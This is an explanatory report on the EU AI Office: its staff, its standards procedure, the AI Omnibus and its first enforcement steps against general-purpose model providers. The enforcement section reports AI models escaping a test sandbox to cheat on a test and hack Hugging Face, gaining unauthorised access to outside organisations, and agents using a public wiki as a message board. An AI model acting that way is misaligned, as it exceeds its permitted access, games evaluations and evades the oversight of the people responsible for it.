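# Heads of sector and senior experts in the European Commission's AI Office

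## What are heads of sector and senior experts, and where do they sit in the AI Office?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that helps apply the EU's AI Act and enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* made it part of DG CNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology, rather than a separate agency. A director runs the Office, and its six heads of unit report to the director. Heads of sector and senior experts come below the heads of unit, alongside lawyers, policy officers and technical specialists. The Commission publishes little about who these people are.

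### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its provisions were due to apply two years later, according to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those at the highest level. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview, lists nine bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Limited-risk systems mostly face transparency duties. For example, chatbots have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes few new rules on everything else.

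General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. A separate set of rules applies to the models themselves, whatever they are used for. All providers of these models must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

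Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Because these are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have to address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control over the AI.

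The voluntary code of practice turns these duties into concrete steps. The Commission missed a 2 May deadline for the code, Euronews (2025) reported, and published it in July 2025. A provider can sign the code to show compliance, or meet the substance of its three chapters in some other way. Commitment 8, for example, requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance) and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

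Enforcement of the model rules began on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

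### From commissioner to officer

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, is the political head of this work. She has a small private office, called a cabinet, and the European Commission publishes its members' names and portfolios. The head of the cabinet handles "senior personnel matters", among other things. The director-general of DG CNECT, the department's top civil servant, ranks below Virkkunen. EU Whoiswho's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (CNECT)*, an entry in the EU's official staff directory, lists Roberto Viola in that post. Lucilla Sioli is the director of the AI Office, one of the directorates under Viola.

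Each of the Office's units has a head, and at least one has a deputy. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Demur Gaspard* describes Gaspard Demur as deputy head of the innovation and policy coordination unit. A head of sector leads a team inside a unit. Officers do the casework and drafting and normally don't manage anyone. Informa Connect's *Elinor Wahal*, a speaker profile for a September 2026 conference, lists her as "Legal and Policy Officer" in the regulation unit, a typical title at that level.

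A head of sector can go on to become a head of unit. Marc Sulon, an official in the Commission's home affairs department, was head of sector for "Smart Borders" before becoming a head of unit in 2019, according to speaker notes from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs border and police databases. So the title marks a step up in responsibility, even though it has little legal standing.

### What the titles mean in the staff rules

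"Head of sector" and "senior expert" are not among the types of post that the Staff Regulations, the law governing EU officials' grades, pay and careers, list for administrators, the career group for graduate-level work. Annex I lists director-general, director, "head of unit or equivalent", "adviser or equivalent" and plain administrator (grades AD5 to AD12), plus two transitional categories for longer-serving staff.

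A head of sector with a permanent post is therefore most likely an administrator in law. Grade and contract determine legal status, while the title is added afterwards and the department can change it. The AI Office's recruitment fits this reading. In a vacancy for the regulation unit, the European Commission (2025) offered a temporary administrator's contract at any grade from AD5 to AD12, a range that runs from recent graduates to people with decades of experience. A call from the European Commission (2026) for contract staff, mainly for the regulation and safety units, fixes the function group and the length of the contract but makes the selection "without prejudice to the eventual job title".

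"Expert" is the more ambiguous of the two words because it also appears in the name of a formal staff category, the seconded national expert. A national government or another public body lends these experts to the Commission for a limited time. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) advertised one such post in the AI Office's regulation unit, for an initial year. Someone listed in a conference programme as a "senior expert" from the AI Office could be a secondee, a fixed-term employee, or a permanent official with long experience and no team.

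No published rule could be found on who appoints heads of sector or senior experts. Since neither title is a type of post under Annex I, the director or director-general presumably appoints them, rather than the commissioners. This is only an inference from the structure of the rules.

The limits on what these officials can decide are clearer. The decision that founded the AI Office gives it the task of "assisting the Commission in the preparation of" decisions, implementing and delegated acts (secondary rules that fill in the Act's details), guidelines, and standardisation requests, which ask the European standards bodies to write technical standards. The Office also investigates possible infringements, collects complaints and evaluates models. A head of sector can draft a guideline, run an evaluation or write the reasoning for a fine, but the resulting decision belongs to the Commission.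 The founding decision itself carries the name of Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, "for the Commission", and nothing in its text gives signing power to a head of sector or a head of unit.

A head of sector who explains at a conference how the AI Office understands a clause of the AI Act may well have drafted the guidance on it. But the remark does not bind the Commission, and the people who sign off may take a different view.

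### The six units and the two advisers

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists units for excellence in AI and robotics, regulation and compliance, AI safety, AI innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. It reports more than 125 staff. A lead scientific adviser and an international affairs adviser sit outside the units.

Two of these units do most of the AI Act work. Regulation and Compliance (A.2) wrote the Commission's original proposal for the Act. It also prepares guidance and secondary legislation, helps draw up codes of practice and follows the work on technical standards. AI Safety (A.3) oversees the evaluation and testing of general-purpose models, especially those with systemic risk. The innovation unit drafted the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, two 2025 programmes to get European companies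 to build and use more AI.

Sioli has led the Office since it opened. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported her appointment in June of that year, together with most of the unit heads: Kilian Gross for regulation, Cécile Huet for robotics, Martin Bailey for societal benefits and Małgorzata Nikowska for innovation. That list did not include the health unit. An undated biography, IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI*, still lists Sioli as director and mentions the AI Continent Action Plan, so it dates from April 2025 or later. A conference agenda from the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, lists Nikowska as head of the innovation unit.

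Gross took over the regulation unit on 16 June 2024, according to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker profile from a privacy professionals' association, and later also became the Office's deputy director. He has since moved to another directorate of DG CNECT, where the Commission named him director for enabling and emerging technologies on 26 November 2025. That post covers supercomputing, quantum technology and chips. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) noted that his start date was still unconfirmed. As of early December 2026, no announcement or press report naming a successor for either of his AI Office posts could be found. This gap matters because the head of A.2 directly supervises the heads of sector who handle legal questions and standards.

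The safety unit, by contrast, began without a head. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 19 December 2025 that Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, would fill a post that had been empty since June 2024. The unit that tests the most powerful models therefore had no permanent head for about 18 months, including when the code of practice came out.

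The post of lead scientific adviser stayed open even longer. In the advertisement quoted by Euronews, the Commission sought someone to ensure "scientific rigor and integrity" across the Office's work on general-purpose models, with a focus on testing them. The post was still vacant in May 2025 and in December. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate at the end of July 2026, days before its enforcement powers began. Abate is a professor of verification and control at Oxford. Researchers in that field develop mathematical methods for proving that a system will behave as intended. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* confirms the role. No source naming the international affairs adviser could be found.

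### How far to trust directories and biographies

Press releases and trade journalists cover senior posts, but there is very little on heads of sector. The organisation chart on the AI Office's web page stops at the units and the two advisers, and the page names none of the people who hold those posts. DG CNECT's organisation chart and the EU Whoiswho directory are fuller, but whether either lists the AI Office's heads of sector is unconfirmed. Any directory listing would also need a date, because an entry is only as current as the department's last update. The institutions supply the data themselves, according to a note in the directory's November 2025 edition (EU Whoiswho, 2025).

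Transparency rules require Commission staff "holding management functions" to publish information about their meetings with outside organisations, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page. The absence of "head of sector" from Annex I suggests that it may not count as a management function. If so, this requirement would not create a public record of those officials' meetings.

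Official meeting reports don't identify the AI Office's staff either. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes presentations by the Office in November 2026 on its enforcement work. It names the forum's new co-chairs and the heads of two other advisory bodies, but nobody from the Office. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which covers a meeting of national representatives two days later, also names no Commission staff. On live cases, a spokesperson speaks for the Commission. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the press got its account from a spokesperson when the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents that month.

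Conference programmes and speaker biographies are the main public evidence for most junior posts, but they can be months out of date. Gross's case shows this well because the date of his move is roughly known. A copy of CPDP's *Kilian Gross*, from a Brussels data protection conference, still listed him as deputy director of the AI Office and head of A.2 on 30 July 2026, eight months after the Commission named him to the other job. RegHorizon's *Kilian Gross* still listed both roles on 25 August. He probably hadn't stayed in them that long. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, a biography for a 2025 research summit, already puts both in the past tense, and Bertuzzi wrote of "a recent departure" that December.

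The two outdated biographies match almost word for word, so they do not corroborate each other. Staff lists compiled by outsiders can also be out of date. EUmatrix, a private database of EU officials, still placed Gross in A.2 in April 2026.

Reports of appointments can also be premature. In June 2024 Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) repeated a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would head the safety unit. Four days later Agence Europe reported that the post was vacant, and it stayed vacant until Delescluse filled it.

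An undated biography can still be useful if it mentions something that can be dated. Demur's biography says that his team "recently drafted" the Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission launched in October 2025, so the text probably comes from around then. An event programme is better evidence because it links a title to a specific day. Neither proves that the person still holds the post. In Gross's case, a press notice showed that the pages were outdated. Heads of sector usually change jobs without such a notice, and the old biography may be all that anyone outside the Commission can find.

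## Who handles legal oversight and standards, and what have they said?

The regulation and compliance unit, A.2, handles both. Yordanka Ivanova, a lawyer who helped draft the AI Act, headed its legal oversight sector in early 2025 and may still do so. Tatjana Evas, also a lawyer, is an officer who represents the AI Office in the committee that writes the Act's technical standards. Neither has much of a public record. The standards procedure is far better documented, largely because a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU institutions, led the Commission to describe it in writing.

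### Yordanka Ivanova

Ivanova started at the Commission in 2011 and has worked on AI regulation in DG CNECT since 2017, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. She has also been a researcher and an attorney outside the Commission, advising companies on EU law. According to the OECD page *Yordanka Ivanova*, she was on the legal team that drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and is in two OECD expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on risk and accountability.

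The Romanian version of a European Commission event page lists Ivanova among the AI Office's speakers as head of the A.2 sector for "legal oversight of implementation" (in translation). This page is the only evidence found that she became a head of sector. The copy dates from 31 March 2025, so she had the title by then. No announcement of her appointment has been found, and her start date is unknown.

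Ivanova has a lower or vaguer title, "Legal and Policy Officer", on her CPDP speaker profile, the OECD page and both of her European Internet Forum profiles. These pages are probably older. The CPDP profile describes the AI Office as still being set up, which points to 2024. The second European Internet Forum profile places her in the AI Office in its heading, but the text below describes her as following "ongoing negotiations" on the AI Act. Those negotiations produced a political deal in December 2023, before the Office existed, so someone seems to have updated only the heading.

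A separate, undated CPDP page, *Yordanka Ivanova*, describes her as a "Senior Policy Expert" specialising in AI, digital policy and telecommunications law. This description is harder to explain and deserves the least weight, because none of the other biographies mentions telecommunications and the wording could fit almost any digital policy official. Ivanova was most likely an officer until some point in 2024 or early 2025 and then became head of sector. It is unconfirmed whether she still holds that post after the departure of the unit's head, Kilian Gross.

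Ivanova's public remarks are even harder to trace than her title. CPDP lists her on the panel "FLOPs and beyond: Decoding the AI Act's Systemic Risk Criteria", which Microsoft organised. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the unit used in the Act's training threshold. As a member of the drafting team, she was well placed to explain why the Act uses a computing threshold. But no report has surfaced of what she said there or at the Commission's own event, a 90-minute session that the Sorbonne law professor Arnaud Latil moderated. No remarks by her on the code of practice or the Commission's guidelines have surfaced either.

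### Irina Orssich

Another OECD page, *Irina Orssich*, lists her as "Head of Sector AI Policy" in DG CNECT. A page also titled *Irina Orssich*, from the Brussels innovation forum Knowledge4Innovation, gives the same title and describes the job as covering "regulatory and socio-economic aspects" of AI. She is a lawyer who previously worked on audiovisual policy, competition and state aid.

An April 2024 copy of *Irina Orssich*, a page from CAIML, an AI research centre at TU Wien, already uses the title. The AI Office did not yet have a director, and none of these biographies mentions the Office. At the time, A.2 was the unit for "AI policy development and coordination", so Orssich's sector was probably part of it. The unit's name and role have since changed. It is unknown whether the sector still exists or whether Orssich still heads it.

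One old remark by Orssich is available on *Irina Orssich*, a page from the US technology policy think tank ITIF. The page lists her as a "Senior Officer" and includes her comment that talks with member states "aim at a coordinated plan" for AI, with EU money from the Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes. The Commission published that plan in December 2018, so the comment is probably from earlier that year. It concerns investment and gives little indication of her views on the AI Act.

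### The officers

Evas has the best-documented portfolio. *Tatjana Evas*, from the AI Standards Hub, a British standards programme, describes her as the AI Office's "lead lawyer" in JTC 21, the committee that drafts the European standards for the AI Act, and in SC 42, its international counterpart. She also coordinates guidance on how the Act fits with laws on particular products. *Tatjana Evas*, from the legal publisher Lexxion, names medical devices, machinery, cybersecurity and cars. It gives the international committee as SC 41, presumably by mistake, since SC 41 deals with the internet of things. According to Lexxion, she joined the EU civil service in 2015 and is a vice-chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance.

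The most recent dated page for Evas is the agenda for *Practical AI Governance*, an IAPP conference session on 20 November 2025, which lists her as "Legal and Policy Officer". Another speaker was Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, a consumer group that takes part in JTC 21. The Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus the day before, partly because the standards were late. No record has turned up of what Evas told the audience about that.

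Elinor Wahal's name appears on slides from the EU AI Office (2025), dated 24 June 2025 and posted on the website of the association of Italian provinces. The slides present standards, codes of practice and delegated powers as ways to make the law "future-proof". The Act sets the duties, and these instruments supply details that officials can update without amending it. The slides came a few weeks before the general-purpose AI code and contain the only comment on codes of practice found from any of these officials. Wahal is also the only one for whom there is evidence from after the AI Omnibus, namely the September 2026 conference profile that lists a "Legal and Policy Officer" in A.2.

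Laura Jugel and Salvatore Scalzo have also been linked to the Commission's legal work on AI. No dated source for their current titles or portfolios has been found, nor have any remarks by either of them. There is no basis for calling Evas, Wahal, Jugel or Scalzo a head of sector.

### How a harmonised standard is made

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve outcomes such as adequate human oversight and cybersecurity, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Regulation 1025/2012, in the European Union's (2024) consolidated text, defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted "on the basis of a request made by the Commission" to help apply EU law. Following one is voluntary, and the European Commission called it "one way to comply" in slides for a standards conference in February 2024. Providers that follow one get a presumption of conformity,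 meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to requirements that the standard covers.

The European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, dated 12 February 2026, gives the fullest account of the procedure:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC. It made the request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and amended it in June 2025 to match the adopted text, according to the European Commission's page on the Act.
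2. Experts draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend as observers, and CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months.
3. The draft goes out to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The national members of CEN and CENELEC then vote on it, and the two bodies ratify the result.
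4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and its original request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only at this point.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

AI Office staff help to prepare the request and are involved at several of the later stages. During drafting, seven DG CNECT officials, five of them from A.2, follow JTC 21 as "European Counsellors". The other two, from teams for cybersecurity and for coordinating digital standards, are less active. The counsellors attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the Act and review drafts. They have no vote and, according to the Commission, don't write any of the text. The Commission did not name any of the seven,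 but Evas is very likely one of them.

The Commission can hire outside consultants for the final assessment of a standard, but for the AI Act it chose to rely on its own staff from A.2, the safety unit A.3 and the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They use a checklist originally written for the consultants. Under that checklist, a standard has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests have to be reproducible. It should set requirements for the product rather than for the company's skills or resources, and it should avoid interpreting the law. Under another of its checklists, the Commission won't recognise a standard if its drafters broke the normal drafting rules.

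A.2 advises the people who write the standards and later helps judge the result. The Commission presents this as an advantage because its officials can spot problems before a draft is finished. Under the consultant system, finished drafts often turned out not to meet the conditions for publication. But officials may find it awkward to reject a text they spent years commenting on.

### Why the standards were late

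By February 2026 the Commission had not published a reference to any harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the high-risk rules were due to apply that August. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "concerned by the delay" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the "challenges" in JTC 21, but did not specify what they were.

By its account, about a dozen officials from A.2, A.3, the standards coordination team and the Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft standard in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one was supposed to cover. These basic matters were still unsettled almost two years after the request.

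The drafters also couldn't rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, for the Act's rules on quality management. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it uses a different idea of "risk" and has a different overall purpose. The drafters also had to cover fundamental rights, whereas harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with product safety. In its January 2025 answers to the group that later complained to the Ombudsman, the European Commission (2025) conceded that adding fundamental rights "might appear as a new challenge". It is easier to write a reproducible test for an overheating battery than for a discriminatory hiring tool. These difficulties don't prove what caused the delay, but a committee that works by consensus would probably have struggled with them on any timetable.

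Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission wasn't planning to use this power, though it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed the assessment. It might issue guidance in the meantime.

### The AI Omnibus

The Commission also responded by moving the deadline. Renate Nikolay, a senior DG CNECT official, told a European Parliament committee hearing on 26 January 2026 that "these standards are not ready" and that the AI Omnibus would therefore allow "a bit more time". The quotation comes from HumanXAI (2026), a commentary site and not an ideal source, but it fits the Commission's written reply to the Ombudsman two weeks later.

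The Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The Council gave final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

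| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and exam scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of the first group gained 16 months and providers of the second gained 12, so older explanations of the Act are out of date. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, gives a transition period of "2 or 3 years" for high-risk systems. That period is now more than three years for the first group and four for the second.

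Wahal's slides from June 2025 are also out of date in how they divide supervision, with the AI Office responsible for general-purpose models and national authorities for AI systems. The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over systems. The Commission's proposal, in a document from the Council of the EU, would put the Office in charge of many systems built on general-purpose models, and of those embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office would supervise a system built on a model if the same provider makes both. A chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model would therefore fall under the AI Office, while a chatbot that another company built on the same model would normally stay with a national authority.

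This raised a question about the AI Office's independence, since it ultimately answers to a politician. In slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission answered that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority (a national body that checks products on sale) but is not legally one, so it is "not subject to the same independence requirements". The Commission also pointed out that it already enforces competition law without a separate agency. The Commission may well be right about the law, but two similar products could still have supervisors with different degrees of protection from political pressure, depending on who trained the model.

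### The complaint about openness

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 about how CEN and CENELEC were drafting the standards. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group argued that if the standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance between industry and everyone else.

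In January 2025 the Commission, referring to the standards bodies, told the group that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and asked, among other questions, how this statement could be reconciled with the court's demand for "detailed monitoring".

The February 2026 reply, which Virkkunen signed, had a noticeably different tone. The Commission now accepted a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content belongs to CEN and CENELEC. It conceded little on openness. A draft standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the Commission considers that the court's ruling on access doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

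The Commission added that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each person. This is plausible, but its claim that it does not receive agendas and minutes "directly" is less convincing, because five A.2 officials have access to the committee's folders on that platform, according to the same reply.

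The two sides also disagreed about who dominates JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large technology companies have too much influence. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on the closed platform, and the Commission has no official figures. The "independent" category is especially doubtful, since a consultant with undisclosed corporate clients might well choose it. The complainant suggested applying the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, but this could exclude AI companies altogether, and they are the main users of the standards and have much of the technical knowledge.

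European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had ruled only on finished standards and had left open whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

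On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it subjects their work to "meaningful substantive review". She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a headline that overstates the complainant's success. The suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC remain private organisations with their own confidentiality rules.

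## Who works on general-purpose AI models and enforcement, and what have they said?

The AI safety unit, A.3, tests the most capable models and shares enforcement with the regulation unit, A.2. Its publicly known specialists are Jan Brauner, Simon Möller and Friederike Grosse-Holz. There is no evidence that any of them is a head of sector. Almost all of the Commission's public statements about enforcement came from Commissioner Virkkunen, the spokesman Thomas Regnier or an unnamed official.

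### The named specialists

All three appear in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from about autumn 2025. Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the safety unit's first staff member. Möller came from Google, and Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The article doesn't give their titles or start dates. Brauner probably started in 2024, when the unit was new and the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three were hired in those rounds.

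Grosse-Holz is the only one of them for whom a title was found. CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, an undated speaker profile, gives the title "Lead of AI Safety" and mentions a background in biology and experience at AISI on the overlap between AI and the life sciences. The post of head of unit was empty until the Commission chose Delescluse in December 2025, so Grosse-Holz may well have led a technical team inside the unit, which is roughly what a head of sector does. However, a conference page is weak evidence for this.

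Neither source quotes any of the three on the AI Act, and it is unconfirmed whether they still work at the Office. Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two people had moved from the Office to AISI in 2025. None of the reports on the first months of enforcement names a head of sector for general-purpose models or for enforcement.

### The code of practice and the dialogue with providers

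Outside experts drafted the general-purpose AI code while the AI Office ran the process. Since January 2026 the Office has moderated a taskforce of the companies that signed it. There were 27 signatories by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer. The officials who will judge whether these companies follow the code therefore also work with them in the taskforce. This may give the officials information they would otherwise have to demand, but it may also make it harder for them to be strict.

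The AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical dialogues with companies, according to its published answers to common questions, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises. The Office expected these dialogues to intensify after August 2026, and planned to use formal powers where voluntary discussions were not enough.

*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 24 March that an unnamed AI Office official wanted providers to be more proactive. The official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones were hesitant to share information, even through the summary of training data, which was already compulsory. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until August 2026, so providers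 risked little by waiting.

### The powers since August 2026

The enforcement powers come from four articles of the AI Act, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out for German readers:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and require access to it |
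| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider before it gives an order under Article 93. In this dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This would let them settle a case without a finding that anyone broke the law.

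The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, not 7 percent as Transformer reports. The higher limit, €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, applies to the Act's banned practices, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

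A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedure. It covers the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and time limits, among other things, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies can see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, so a fine is unlikely to come quickly, even in a strong case.

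The Office has also opened a tool for complaints about AI systems, a confidential tool for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a channel where businesses that build on someone else's model can report problems, according to the European Commission.

### The first requests for information

The first letters, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55, which sets out their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office "very cooperative" until then and took the letters to mean that the grace period was over.

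Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), an AFP report, described the letters as a preliminary step that could lead to formal investigations. The Commission did not name the recipients.

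Commission officials have not been entirely consistent about who received the requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, wrote that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. But on 9 October Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. With more than 30 recipients, both descriptions could be partly true. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not in the first batch, because both were already talking to the Office and reports of formal requests to them date from October.

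### The autumn test over incidents at AI labs

Those October requests concerned two incidents that became public in July. OpenAI's models broke out of a secure test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

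A third case followed in September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

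At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, but considered one unlikely.

Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office had described this sequence in its published answers, with dialogue first and formal powers if dialogue fell short. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said, without naming any company, that the Office's requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".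 One of the security questions was whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.

The Commission also turned to its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on the Act. The Commission says it convened a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models, and AI that helps to improve itself. The panel met again on 23 November, this time partly in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

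Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers have argued that it therefore does not cover the July incidents, both of which happened during tests.

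People familiar with the Commission's thinking say instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. This argument has some merit, since a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and a leaky test environment is a risk it controls. But the exemption looks like a serious obstacle if the model was not yet on the market, so the argument may depend on which models were involved and whether customers could already use them. Excluding a break-in by an unreleased model would be an awkward result for an Act that covers a chatbot's documentation.

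In its October requests, the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations, according to Stanciuc. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Four months after the powers took effect, there was no public sign of a formal proceeding or a fine.

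Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Regnier had said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper".

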